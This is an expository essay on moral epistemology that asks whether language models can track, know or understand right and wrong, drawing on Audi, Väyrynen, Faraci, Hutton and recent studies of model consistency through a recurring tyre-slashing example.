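# Can machines tell right from wrong? Moral perception, intuition and the routes to moral knowledge

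## What it would mean for a machine to track right and wrong

Moral epistemology is the philosophical study of how anyone could know that an action is right or wrong. For most of its history, philosophers asked this only about humans. In the 2020s, people began to put moral questions to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. The models respond with judgements, such as that a remark was cruel, that a landlord's terms are unfair, or that a daughter ought to tell her father the truth. A *verdict* is a judgement of this kind, that a particular action has a particular moral feature. A machine's verdict might be correct because the machine repeats what people usually say about such cases, or because something in the machine responds to whatever makes the action wrong.

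Opinions differ about how good these verdicts are. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes current systems as "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the university's *UAB Reporter* (2026) that many ordinary people in recent studies prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to that of the New York Times's Ethicist column. But he does not believe current systems have moral competence. Both views could be right, because they concern different achievements. Distinguishing them requires some vocabulary, most of which philosophers developed for human judges.

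### The slashed tyres

In *Moral Perception Defended*, Robert Audi (2015) gives the example of seeing one person wrong another by seeing the first slash the other's tyres. In a slightly adapted version, a man kneels beside his neighbour's car at night and slashes all four tyres. Nearly everyone will say that he acted wrongly. Wrongness is a *moral feature* of his action; other actions might be cruel, unjust or obligatory. The *base facts* are the non-moral facts on which the moral feature depends: the knife went through the rubber, the car belongs to the neighbour, and the neighbour had not agreed to this. Audi holds that a wrong act is always wrong because of something else about it, such as its being a lie, a broken promise or a stabbing.

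Only some base facts affect whether an act is wrong. The neighbour's ownership of the car counts against the act, so it is a *morally relevant feature*, unlike the car's green colour. Ownership matters most here, but it is invisible. Audi notes that what a witness observes in such a case may reflect what the witness already knows about whose car it is. He does not discuss machines, but the point applies to them too. A system given a video clip, or a one-line description that doesn't mention an owner, lacks the fact on which the verdict depends.

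Philosophers call the dependence of moral features on base facts *supervenience*, and they usually state it as a ban: no moral difference without a difference in the base facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* illustrates the ban with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. Hold fixed the sum, the method, the customers' trust, what he did with the money and everything that followed. It then seems impossible that a second embezzlement could match the first in all these respects and yet be right. A stricter statement is that, necessarily, if an action has a moral feature F, it has some base property G such that, necessarily, whatever has G has F:

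□∀x [Fx → ∃G (Gx ∧ □∀y (Gy → Fy))]

Here □ means "necessarily", and the second □ matters more than it may seem to. Without it the ban would hold only among actions within a single possible world, and the actual slashing could be wrong while an exact duplicate in an imagined world was fine. Anyone who tests a judge with invented cases relies on the stronger version. (What exactly belongs in the base is a harder question than it looks. "Natural facts" is the usual answer, but philosophers use "natural" in wildly different ways, and one who identifies goodness with pleasantness may not accept "non-moral facts" either. For tyres nothing hangs on this.)

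The entry also gives a version about judges instead of actions, on which anyone who treats two cases as morally different while believing them identical in every base respect makes a mistake. This makes it possible to test a judge without knowing the correct verdict. Two descriptions of the slashing that give the same facts in different words should get the same verdict. But supervenience is only the claim that moral features and base facts vary together. It doesn't explain anything, and a judge could get that pattern right with no idea of what makes the act wrong.

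Verdicts also use two kinds of terms. *Thin* terms, such as "wrong", "right", "ought" and "permissible", evaluate an act but hardly describe it, while *thick* terms, such as "cruel", "selfish" and "tactful", do both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out, a bad act counts as selfish only if the agent also put himself ahead of others to some degree. The man who slashed the tyres acted spitefully if he did it out of malice, but if he did it to delay a pursuer, his act may have been wrong without being spiteful.

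The philosopher John McDowell argues that someone who does not share a moral community's outlook could not predict which new cases its members would apply a thick term to. On this view, a person who could not enter the sexual morality behind "lewd", even in imagination, would never master the word. The entry does not apply the argument to machines, but if a language model does predict how people extend "lewd" or "cruel" to new cases, then either it has picked up something of the outlook along with the words or it is a counterexample to McDowell's claim. Successful prediction alone would not settle which.

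### What should change the verdict

In most moral theories, several considerations can compete. A *pro tanto reason* counts for or against an action and has real weight even when other considerations outweigh it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, in a passage that the teaching site Sophia quotes, distinguishes it from a *prima facie* reason, which appears to be a reason but may not be one. An *overall verdict* is the act's moral status once all the reasons have been weighed.

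The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* has a simple case. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. If breaking the promise is the only cost of saving the child, you must save the child. The promise still counts; the child's life counts for more. A standard principle generalises this: an option is permissible just when no alternative has weightier reasons behind it. (The entry goes on to refine the principle, partly because it seems to demand too much of people who spend money on themselves.)

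Some circumstances *disable* a reason instead of outweighing it. If someone extracted the promise by coercion, for example, then arguably it never gave any reason to keep it. Disabling and outweighing can lead to the same overall verdict, but an outweighed reason can still matter afterwards. A person who breaks a real promise to save a child still owes the friend an explanation.

The variants below illustrate these points by changing one base fact of the tyre case at a time. They are adaptations that neither Audi nor the Encyclopedia works through. The last column describes a crude imitator, a system that has learned only that the words "slashes the tyres" usually go with the verdict "wrong".

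| Case | The damage to the neighbour's property | Tracking judge | Crude imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is the neighbour's | Counts against the act | Wrong | Wrong |
| The car is the man's own | Does not occur | Not wrong | Wrong |
| The neighbour asked him to do it | Is no reason against the act, because the request disables it | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Kidnappers are about to use the neighbour's car | Counts against the act, but the victim's safety outweighs it | Not wrong, though he may owe the neighbour new tyres | Wrong |
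| The neighbour's car is grey, not green | Counts against the act | Wrong | Wrong |

The kidnapping case assumes that the man knows about the plan and has no less destructive way to stop it. If a phone call to the police would stop the kidnappers just as surely, there are better reasons to call, and slashing the tyres becomes wrong again.

An imitator trained on more text could give the right verdict in every row of this table by matching each case to the most similar ones it had read, because people have written a great deal about owners, favours and emergencies. Distinguishing it from a judge that tracks right and wrong requires combinations that few people have written about. For example, the neighbour might have asked for the slashing but sold the car an hour ago, and the man knows it.

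*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five dimensions: identifying morally relevant features, weighting them, assigning moral reasons to them, synthesising a coherent judgement, and recognising gaps in the information. The last is needed because the right response is sometimes a question. A judge who is good at it, and who hears only that a man is slashing a car's tyres, will ask whose car it is.

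### Four achievements

The least demanding achievement is to *give acceptable verdicts*, ones that thoughtful people would endorse. May and his colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, call this moral performance in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. Most tests measure this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus primarily on whether models can match human judgements. The Cosmos Institute's essay recommends putting any moral problem to one of the best models and reading the answer, which also tests performance.

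To *track moral features* is to make judgments that depend on those features and don't merely match them by luck. Tracking does not require a mind. A thermometer tracks temperature without believing anything about it, and a machine could in principle track wrongness in the same way.

*Knowing* that an act is wrong requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* lists three necessary conditions for knowledge that epistemologists of the 1960s generally agreed on: the proposition is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The belief condition is hard to apply to machines because philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. One way to avoid this dispute is to ask whether a person who formed a belief the way the model forms its verdict would thereby have knowledge.

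*Understanding* why an act is wrong means grasping that the neighbour's ownership and lack of consent make it wrong, and being able to apply this to a new case. A child can know that something is wrong because a trustworthy parent said so, without knowing why it is wrong. Adults often do little better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* reports that many people are "dumbfounded" when psychologists ask them to give reasons for their moral intuitions.

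Language models give reasons fluently, but those reasons may have played no part in producing the verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) attributes this to the systems' design, which does not guarantee that the process behind a moral output resembles the reasoning shown in it. The *Nature* paper calls this the *facsimile problem*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. A model's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of understanding on their own, but they become better evidence if they predict what the model will output when someone changes the facts they mention.

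Moral competence, which May finds missing, means producing appropriate outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations. It includes tracking and much of understanding. It does not obviously require belief, so a system could have it without meeting the traditional conditions for knowledge.

### Reliability, sensitivity and safety

Tracking right and wrong requires getting them right by more than luck, and philosophers have defined this requirement in several ways. The simplest is *reliability*. A process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it.

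But a success rate depends on the mix of cases. Suppose that 95 of every 100 tyre-slashings people ask about involve someone else's car, no permission and no emergency. The crude imitator, which answers "wrong" every time, is then right 95% of the time. If the first four rows of the table come up equally often instead, the same imitator is right 25% of the time.

The imitator lacks *sensitivity*. In Robert Nozick's formulation, a person knows P by a certain method only if, were P false, the person would not believe P by that method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* writes this as ¬P □→ ¬B(P), where the boxed arrow means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". The imitator fails this condition because it would have said "wrong" even if the car had been the man's own, which would have made that verdict false. Because of supervenience,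 any situation in which the verdict is false must differ from the original in some base fact, so a tester can look for insensitivity by changing base facts.

Nozick conceded that his sensitivity condition does not apply to necessary truths, because they could not have been false. Many philosophers think that basic moral principles, if true at all, are necessary. So we can use the condition to test the belief that what this man did was wrong, which could have been false, but perhaps not the belief that cruelty is wrong.

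A belief is *safe* if the believer could not easily have been wrong in forming it that way. Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. The person's belief is true and has decent grounds, but it is unsafe because a glance a minute later would have produced a false one. Ernest Sosa writes the safety condition as B(P) □→ P, which means that if the person were to believe P, P would be true. Duncan Pritchard's weaker version allows a few errors in situations fairly near the actual one but none in the nearest. He also extends it to necessary truths by requiring that the same method not easily lead to a false belief about something else.

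The formulas for sensitivity and safety are contrapositives of each other, but conditionals of this kind are not equivalent to their contrapositives. On a street where nobody would damage his own car or ask a neighbour to do it, the nearest permissible slashing would be in a far-fetched emergency. The imitator's "wrong" is safe there, since no nearby situation makes it false, but it is insensitive, since the verdict would be the same in the emergency. Critics of sensitivity think that it demands too much in this way. It implies, for instance, that nobody knows that she is not a brain in a vat, since she would believe the same thing if she were one.

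Which situations count as near is vague, as defenders of safety admit, and the scale on which people use language models makes a difference to the answer. A witness may see one tyre-slashing in a lifetime. A system that millions of people consult will sooner or later meet the owner, the favour and the emergency. Possibilities that were remote for the witness are routine for the machine, and a method that ignores them is not safe in its hands. (This is an extension of the safety literature, which has human believers in view.)

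Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine leading models against a related pair of demands. A system's choices should stay the same when rewording doesn't alter the morally relevant features, and should respond when those features change. The researchers placed the models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a leak, but its instructions tell it to wait for legal review. Each situation was written in five wordings and at five levels of severity, and each of the 25 combinations was run 100 times per model. Rewording alone shifted the rate at which a model chose an option by up to 99 percentage points at a single level of severity, and no model was coherent across all three jobs.

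The 99 points are a worst case, not an average, and what Libert and colleagues call a verdict is an action the agent takes, not a judgement on somebody else's action. Even so, where swings that large occur, the choice is unsafe because a few different words would have reversed it. Passing would not have shown that the agent's choices were right, since a judge that called every slashing of a neighbour's tyres permissible, in every wording, would be perfectly stable. Libert and colleagues accept this and present their conditions as a minimum for any acceptable system.

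### How a language model comes to give a verdict

The network is first trained to predict text. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Although the training objective doesn't refer to wrongness, the text contains many passages about it.

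The developer then trains the network further on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. In some variants, an AI system rates the answers using a list of written principles. Libert and colleagues describe refusing dangerous requests and complying with policy as primary objectives of this stage. The rater's approval shapes the network's verdicts, and it tracks the moral features of actions only as far as the rater does.

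When a user asks a question, the system builds its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely pieces. Each candidate's chance is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the network's score for it and T is the temperature. The same question can therefore get "wrong" one time and "not wrong" the next, so a model has a distribution of verdicts on the slashed tyres, and a single answer is one draw from it. Libert and colleagues report agentic tests in which changing the temperature alone moved the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points.

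### What there might be to track

All of this has assumed that the man's act has a moral feature for a verdict to follow. According to *moral realism*, it does. Slashing the neighbour's tyres is wrong whatever anyone thinks about it, either because wrongness is a natural property or because it is a further property that no natural description captures. Tracking can then be taken literally, as verdicts following moral features. Realism is also the view most vulnerable to debunking arguments, on which a belief loses its justification if its causes had nothing to do with its truth.

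*Constructivists* hold that moral truths are what some procedure or standpoint yields, such as the principles people would agree on under fair conditions. On this view, a machine tracks wrongness if its verdicts follow what the procedure would yield. Human judgements seem a more natural source of evidence for a constructivist than for a realist, though what people say offhand may differ from what they would agree to on reflection.

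For *expressivists*, "that was wrong" primarily expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and an attitude is no more true or false than a command. In its simplest form, the view leaves no moral truths for a machine to track. The question becomes whether machines have attitudes to express, and whether their outputs fit the attitudes people would want them to have. Some expressivists, including Simon Blackburn, argue that they are still entitled to speak of moral truth and knowledge, in which case most of the conditions above apply again. The demand for consistency applies even without moral truth. R. M. Hare, whose work gave ethical supervenience its name, himself thought that moral language serves mainly to prescribe.

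*Error theory*, which J. L. Mackie defended, is the view that moral claims are attempts to state facts, as realists think, but that there are no such facts. If so, every claim that an act is wrong is false, including the one about the tyres. A machine could still give acceptable and perhaps useful verdicts, but neither it nor anyone else could track, know or understand wrongness.

If there is something to track, a judge needs a route to it, and there are five candidates. The first is perception. A judge might perceive the wrongness of the slashing in seeing it, as Audi thinks people can. The second is intuition, or grasping that destroying a neighbour's property is wrong without inferring it from any other belief. The third is emotion, if indignation can reveal a wrong as fear can reveal a danger. The fourth is inference from a principle about property and the fact of whose car it is. The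 fifth is learning from human judgement, by applying what people have said about thousands of other cases to this one.

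## Seeing that an action is wrong

People often talk as if they could settle a moral question by looking. In the best-known example, from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, you round a corner and find some hoodlums pouring petrol on a cat and setting fire to it. Harman says you do not need to work out that this is wrong, because you can see that it is.

People use "see" loosely. Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, notes that a physicist can "see" a proton by seeing a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, and that people "see" that one statement does not follow from another. He therefore states the claim more strictly, as the view that at least some moral features can figure in the contents of accurate perceptual experience. The content of an experience is, roughly, how things must be for the experience to be accurate. An experience of a ripe lemon is accurate only if something yellow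 is there, so yellowness is part of its content. On the view philosophers call *contentful moral perception*, wrongness can be part of an experience's content too, along with shape, colour and pitch. *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?* uses the term in this sense.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* discusses a different claim, that sensory experience justifies some moral beliefs without inference. Someone could hold either claim without the other. If wrongness appeared in a person's experience only because of prejudice, the experience would not justify any moral belief. Conversely, the philosopher Sarah McGrath thinks perception could justify moral beliefs even if experience contained only colours, shapes, depth and motion.

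### Audi's account

A dog that watches the man slash his neighbour's tyres sees an act that is wrong. Audi holds that the dog need not see the act's wrongness, just as someone can see a beautiful painting without seeing its beauty. His theory of moral perception is meant to explain what the human witness has that the dog doesn't.

On Audi's account, we perceive many things by perceiving other things. He compares this with action. I greet you by raising my hand, but I don't raise my hand by doing anything else. In the same way, I see a tree by seeing the shape and colour of its foliage, and a witness sees the wrong by seeing some of the base facts that make the act wrong.

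The dog sees those too, so Audi adds the perceiver's response to them. Suppose families are queuing for food, one box each, and a family smaller than the others gets a larger box. An onlooker may have a sense of injustice, which could be an emotion or just a feeling that the distribution doesn't fit the need. She feels that this sense is connected to its ground, the unequal boxes. It normally disposes her to believe that the distribution is wrong *because* it gives more to one family in the same need, though she may not form the belief.

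The philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected that adding outrage to the perception of a stabbing does not produce a perception with moral content. Audi replies that the moral response is integrated with the perception of the base facts, not added to it. This reply depends heavily on what "integrated" means. One way to make the term more precise, which goes a little beyond Audi, is to require that the response change with its grounds. For example, if the onlooker learns that two families are sharing the larger box, her sense of injustice should fade.

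Audi relies most on a comparison between seeing that an action is wrong and seeing that someone is angry. We see that a man is furious by seeing him redden and scream. Reddening and screaming are effects of anger, whereas a stabbing is a ground of wrongness, but Audi thinks that either can give knowledge, since we can know a thing "by its effects that mark it or by its causes that guarantee it". He does not claim that wrongness itself acts on the eye. When he recognises his friend Rosaria at an airport, her colouring and shape produce the perception, but he still sees Rosaria. Nor does he claim that injustice looks like anything in the way a box does. We can map a box's size and shape by feeling it in the dark, but no such mapping exists for injustice.

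We can replace the dog with a camera and a classifier, a network that people have trained on labelled video to output "wrong" or "not wrong". Audi doesn't discuss such devices, but his account suggests what would make one relevantly like a human rather than like the dog.

Producing the word "wrong" is neither sufficient nor necessary for seeing that an action is wrong. Audi thinks that a small child may have some moral sensibility before having moral concepts. He imagines a toddler who is upset when a babysitter slaps her sibling into tears, but not upset in the same way when the sibling cries just as hard over a stubbed toe. Clips of these two scenes would make a good test for the classifier because the crying is the same in both, so it would have to respond to the slap to pass. It would also have to respond to what makes an action wrong, not to features that usually accompany wrong actions.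 For example, if most vandals in the training footage wear hoods and work at night, the network may have learned to detect hoods and darkness.

Audi holds that perception of any kind involves some appearance in consciousness, so if nothing appears to the camera, it still does not perceive the tyres, let alone the wrong. A good classifier would have something like the moral response that the dog lacks, but not the dog's experience.

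For moral *knowledge*, however, Audi requires that the process behind the judgement be adequately evidential, "say, reliable", and that its connection with moral features not be accidental. A classifier that responded to the right grounds could meet that standard. So on this account, consciousness may be necessary for perceiving wrongness but not for tracking it.

### Why believe in moral perception?

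One attraction of the perceptual view is its simplicity. If someone knows that an act is wrong in the way she knows that there is a cat on the mat, then morality needs no special faculty, and replies to general scepticism about perception will also cover moral scepticism. Perception also stops a regress of justification, because an experience can support a belief without itself needing support, whereas a belief that rests on other beliefs is only as good as they are. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of intuition and of emotion can claim some of the same benefits.

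A second consideration is the role of experience in moral thinking. McGrath argues that much of our basic evidence in ethics consists of judgements about single cases. A person sees that it is good when a particular father hugs his child, and only later concludes that such hugs are usually good. People who advise a friend to leave a partner tend to draw on relationships they have known, not on a principle about relationships. This seems right as a description, but it doesn't show that the original judgements came from perception. Someone could have inferred that yesterday's hug was good and still use that judgement as evidence today.

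Another argument starts from what moral experience is like. It uses a method called *phenomenal contrast*, which the philosopher Susanna Siegel developed for features other than moral ones. In one of her cases, you see the silhouette of one object bump into another, which starts to roll. In a second case, the other object starts to move whenever the first approaches, and the two never touch. The scenes seem different, and Siegel thinks the best explanation is that you see causation only in the first.

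Preston Werner applies the method to morality, and Väyrynen gives a version with two witnesses to the burning of the cat, Norma and Alex. Norma is horrified, and the act immediately strikes her as bad. Alex recognises the cat's distress from its behaviour but has no capacity for affective empathy, and he has to work out that the act is bad from norms he has learned. Their experiences surely differ. Werner explains such a difference by saying that badness figures in the experience of someone like Norma but not in that of someone like Alex. But Norma also has feelings that Alex lacks, and these might account for the whole difference.

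If moral features do appear in experience, the usual explanation is *cognitive penetration*, the influence of beliefs, desires and other attitudes on perceptual experience itself. A new worker at a nature reserve learns which plants are Queen Anne's lace, and after a while they stand out to her. Perhaps a moral upbringing makes cruelty stand out in the same way. But the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl have argued that most experiments cited as evidence of cognitive penetration have other explanations, such as shifts of attention. And when people learn to recognise a new kind of thing, researchers find changes in the brain's perceptual system, whereas if cognitive penetration were responsible, the changes should be in the systems for thought.

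Although the encyclopedia does not draw the comparison, training a vision network resembles this second process, perceptual learning, more than cognitive penetration. The labels change the network that processes the image, and once training ends, no outside belief has to influence that processing. McGrath's version of moral perception would suit such a network best. On her view, experience trains our perceptual system to detect morally relevant stimuli, such as the whimper of a kicked dog, and perception justifies a moral belief when the trained system reliably tracks the moral facts, even if moral features do not appear in experience.

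### Looks, causes and imagined cases

Michael Huemer and others object that perception can justify a moral belief only if the moral feature, such as wrongness, looks some way. They argue that no moral feature does, so perception justifies no moral beliefs.

Justin McBrayer replies by distinguishing several meanings of "look". If we can see only what looks the same to everyone, then we can't see cars either, since people standing in different places see different shapes. If we can see only what always looks the same to one person, then we can't see danger, but we can apparently see that a rattlesnake and a loaded gun are both dangerous even though they look nothing alike. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McBrayer misses the most important meaning, in which a thing's look is what it is like to see it. Nobody has convincingly described what it is like to see wrongness, so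 the objection stands for now.

In that form the objection does not apply to a machine that has no experiences and is only supposed to track wrongness, but a related problem does. Classifiers can learn categories whose members look as different as rattlesnakes and guns, but they cannot learn from images a difference that the images don't show, such as whose tyres the man is slashing. Human witnesses fill such gaps with background knowledge. In Audi's example, someone may hear the wrong in an insulting remark only because she knows the conventions of the culture. A classifier would need a substitute for that knowledge.

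A different objection is that wrongness causes nothing. To perceive a feature, one must stand in a suitable causal relation to it; nobody can stand in such a relation to a moral feature; so nobody perceives one. McBrayer rejects the second premise on each of three realist views:

- If moral features are like colours, then the base facts cause the experience, much as something other than brownness causes us to see a chair as brown, and we perceive the feature all the same.
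- If moral features simply are natural features, they cause things as other natural features do.
- If they are non-natural, they still supervene on natural features that do cause our experiences. McBrayer thinks this is enough, because the purpose of the causal requirement was to rule out an accidental match between belief and fact.

The last reply seems too quick. Supervenience ties wrongness to the base facts, but it doesn't guarantee that the perceiver's response tracks wrongness. Someone brought up to admire cruelty responds to the same base facts just as regularly, but with approval. Likewise, a classifier whose labels were systematically mistaken would respond regularly to slashed tyres and be wrong every time. To show that a match is not accidental, we also need to explain why the perceiver has the right response to those facts.

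James Hutton and Daniel Wodak object to moral perception by pointing out that we also make moral judgements about cases nobody perceives. Someone who reads about the brutalities of slavery in a novel can form a justified belief that slavery is wrong, though she sees only words on a page. A philosopher can make a moral judgement about an imagined runaway trolley. If intuition or emotion explains these judgements and can also explain those of eyewitnesses, they argue, we have no reason to suppose that eyewitnesses use anything else.

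Defenders of moral perception can fairly reply that they only claimed that perception justifies *some* moral beliefs. But they still need to explain what justifies moral beliefs about imagined cases, and the explanation must not also cover cases we see, since perception would then be unnecessary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have yet to provide such an explanation. The objection is more pressing for machines, because most moral verdicts that people request from language models concern written descriptions, and the models do not reach those verdicts by perceiving the act.

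### Väyrynen's alternative

Väyrynen accepts most of what defenders of moral perception say about Norma. He agrees that the burning of the cat immediately strikes her as bad, and that her revulsion and her verdict feel like a single experience. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that beliefs can alter perception and that people can see more than colours and shapes. But he thinks she reaches her verdict by an implicit inference, or some other habitual transition in thought, from what she sees and the moral beliefs she already holds. On his view, she doesn't notice this step because training has made it so quick.

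One of his reasons is that the argument from Norma's experience would prove too much. Marie, an experienced physicist, sees a vapour trail and is immediately struck that a proton has gone by. Her response reliably tracks protons, she would not easily have it if no proton were there, and it leads her straight to a belief. Norma's response to badness has the same features, but few people would conclude from them that protons figure in Marie's visual experience. Trained judgement seems enough to explain Marie's response.

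An example about two wine tasters supports the same conclusion. Greg, a winemaker, says he tastes various qualities in a wine and classifies it as fine on that basis. Michael, a connoisseur, says he can taste the fineness. Väyrynen sees no reason to think Michael can distinguish anything Greg can't, though their judgements differ in how immediate they feel.

He also makes a version of the point about imagined cases. We respond in much the same way to a street child in front of us, a photograph of one and a written report of one. A single capacity that takes inputs from perception, imagination and belief would explain all three responses, whereas contentful moral perception would need a supplement to explain the last two.

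People also check their moral reactions the way they would check an inference, which fits his account. If you suspect that a barn is only a painted façade, you look more closely, but when you doubt a moral reaction, you usually imagine the situation from another perspective or search for a consideration you had missed.

The best evidence on the other side is that some moral appearances, like some visual illusions, persist after we stop believing them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than the other after you have measured them and found them equal. Similarly, a utilitarian who has convinced herself that some horrible act is justified may be unable to stop seeing it as wrong. Väyrynen replies that habits and emotions can persist in the same way. He adds that moral appearances often do change with belief, as when people who give up meat begin to see meat-eating differently,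 though he admits that this evidence is anecdotal.

Audi replies differently. He agrees that background beliefs can influence what someone perceives, and that a person can base one belief on another without conscious inference, but he denies that a perceptual moral belief is *based* on background beliefs. A child who watches a stabbing may have grounds for thinking that the attacker is doing wrong without yet believing that stabbings in general are wrong. If such children exist, Väyrynen's explanation, which relies on background moral beliefs, does not cover every case. It still seems the better explanation of Norma's case, because everyone already accepts that practised judgement can be fast and full of feeling, and her case gives no reason to think that badness is also part of what she sees.

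Neither philosopher applies this dispute to machines. For a trained system, the dispute no longer concerns how the verdict feels and becomes partly a question about architecture. Many systems that accept images have an encoder that processes the picture and a language model that works on the encoder's output. If the encoder supplies only something equivalent to "man, knife, tyre", and the language model reaches the verdict by combining this with what it has learned from text, the system has roughly the structure that Väyrynen attributes to Norma. If the encoder already separates wrongful acts from innocent ones before any text plays a part, the system is closer to McGrath's picture of a trained perceptual system.

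Researchers could investigate this by finding the internal pattern that leads a system to answer "wrong" when it processes a photograph, and checking whether the same pattern occurs when it processes a written description of the scene. A shared pattern would suggest one general capacity, but we still wouldn't know whether the verdicts are any good. Väyrynen thinks that even if beliefs did shape moral perception, the rule would be "garbage in, garbage out", with unjustified background beliefs leading to unjustified verdicts. The same holds if the beliefs enter through an inference.

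### Faraci's argument from prior moral knowledge

Faraci, in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, allows that people may perceive wrongness and asks how much moral knowledge this could explain. He starts with an example about perceiving anger. A bus cuts off Norm and Vera's car, Vera scowls, and Norm perceives that she is angry. Norm has no direct access to Vera's mind, so his perception of her anger rests on his experience of her scowl. That perception can give him knowledge that she is angry only if he already knows, in some sense, that her scowls go with anger.

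1. If a perception of X rests on an experience of something else, Y, it yields knowledge only through background knowledge that relates X to Y.
2. Perceptions of moral features always rest on non-moral experiences.
3. So perceptions of moral features yield knowledge only through background knowledge that relates moral features to non-moral ones.

He calls this background knowledge knowledge of *moral bridge principles*. An example is that causing suffering is wrong.

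To support the second step, Faraci proposes a test that removes the wrongness but keeps the appearances, by giving the hoodlums an animatronic cat and holographic flames. An onlooker who doesn't know about the trick will still "perceive" that they are doing wrong, so her perception presumably depended on the appearances in the original case too. He expects the same result for any moral feature.

Faraci concludes that perception cannot be the only source of moral knowledge, even if it is one source. The onlooker might have learned the bridge principle by seeing many cats tortured, perceiving each time that it was wrong, and generalizing. But each of those perceptions needed a bridge principle of its own. If that was the principle that causing suffering is wrong, we can ask how she knew that principle, and so on. At some point she must have learned a moral principle in some way other than perception.

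Faraci cannot completely rule out one exception. Vera's experience of a bus may just be her experience of certain shapes and colours, which she can think about in two ways, and then no bridge is needed. If experiencing suffering and experiencing wrongness were one experience in the same sense, the argument would fail. He doubts that they are, partly because of an example of McGrath's. Alice believes on scriptural authority that homosexuality is wrong, then gets to know the gay couple next door and gradually comes to see nothing wrong with their relationship. At first she experienced the relationship's non-moral features without seeing that it was permissible, so the two experiences seem to be distinct.

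Werner replies that the first step demands too much if it requires background knowledge that people could put into words. We all recognize chairs when we see them, even though hardly anyone can state a theory of chairs. He thinks "thin" background knowledge is enough, meaning information below the level of belief that reliably takes a perceiver from one feature to another.

This describes a trained classifier fairly accurately. It can't state a theory of chairs, but its internal numbers reliably turn pixels into the label "chair". If Werner is right, another network could in principle reach the label "wrong" in the same way, with no explicit moral principle inside it.

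But a remark in one of Faraci's notes raises a problem for this idea. He imagines Carla, who learned the word "wrong" as a child from adults who pointed at things and called them wrong. She may now respond directly to suffering as wrong. Faraci calls this a hollow victory for moral perception, since someone still has to explain how the adults knew. "Bus" doesn't raise this problem, because the concept could have begun with people pointing at buses. He doubts that the concept of wrongness could have begun that way, since it always makes sense to ask whether the things someone pointed at really are wrong.

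Faraci is writing about people, but labelling training data is pointing on a large scale. How the classifier could know that an act is wrong therefore depends largely on how its labellers knew. The network learns to reproduce their judgements quickly, whether they reasoned carefully from good principles or guessed. It may still track wrongness, just as a thermometer tracks temperature even though someone calibrated it. But it would not have a perceptual route to moral knowledge that is independent of human judgement.

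The animatronic cat example is also a reason for care in testing such systems. A classifier that condemns a staged tyre-slashing on a film set is mistaken, but an uninformed human witness would make the same mistake.

### Noticing what matters

Vance and Werner defend a weaker claim, which Hutton (2023) explains and criticises in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*. According to *attentional moral perception*, people's perceptual attention tends to be sensitive to morally relevant features, and changes in attention can change moral judgements. The claim requires only that people tend to notice features such as someone's wince of pain, not that wrongness itself appears in their experience.

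Vance and Werner use this to explain three abilities of morally skilled people. First, such people notice what others miss. On a crowded subway train, for example, one passenger is distinctly aware of a woman's discomfort while another pays her no attention. Second, they judge more accurately whether someone is suffering. Third, they pick out part of a busy scene as a situation that calls for moral assessment before they apply any theory to it. Hutton accepts all three and strengthens the case for the second with evidence from laboratory experiments. Arrows on a screen direct people's attention towards or away from the place where a target is about to appear, and people report the target's features more accurately when they are attending to the right place.

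Many neural networks also contain a mechanism called attention, which controls how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of the others. Despite the shared name, it may not do the same job as human attention. We can still ask whether a system's verdict depends more on a morally relevant detail, such as a wince, or on an irrelevant one, such as the upholstery. Kilov and colleagues' first dimension of moral competence, identifying morally relevant features, is close to what Vance and Werner describe.

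Hutton argues that attention alone cannot provide moral knowledge. Many morally relevant facts cannot be perceived. To judge a remark that contains a racist dog whistle, for example, a listener has to know about social relations and how the phrase came to be used. Even someone who noticed every relevant fact would still have noticed only non-moral facts, and Hutton doubts that, apart from a few trivial cases, any valid inference leads from purely non-moral premises to a moral conclusion. An observer therefore needs something besides attention to get from "she is in pain and he is causing it" to "he is wronging her". A torturer, for instance, may pay very close attention to his victim's pain. So if researchers find that a network's output depends mainly on the victim's face, they have evidence that the network responds to a relevant feature, but not that it gives the feature the right significance.

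Hutton thinks attention also cannot explain *moral conversion*, in which an experience leads someone to a moral belief that contradicts her existing ones. His example is Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed in an ethics of progress that sometimes justified capital punishment. Then he watched an execution in Paris. When he saw the head part from the body and heard it thump into the box, he understood "with my whole being" that no theory of progress could justify it. Tolstoy already knew that guillotines cut off heads. If the execution had only drawn his attention to such facts, he should have applied his theory to them and gone on approving. Hutton thinks emotion explains the change.

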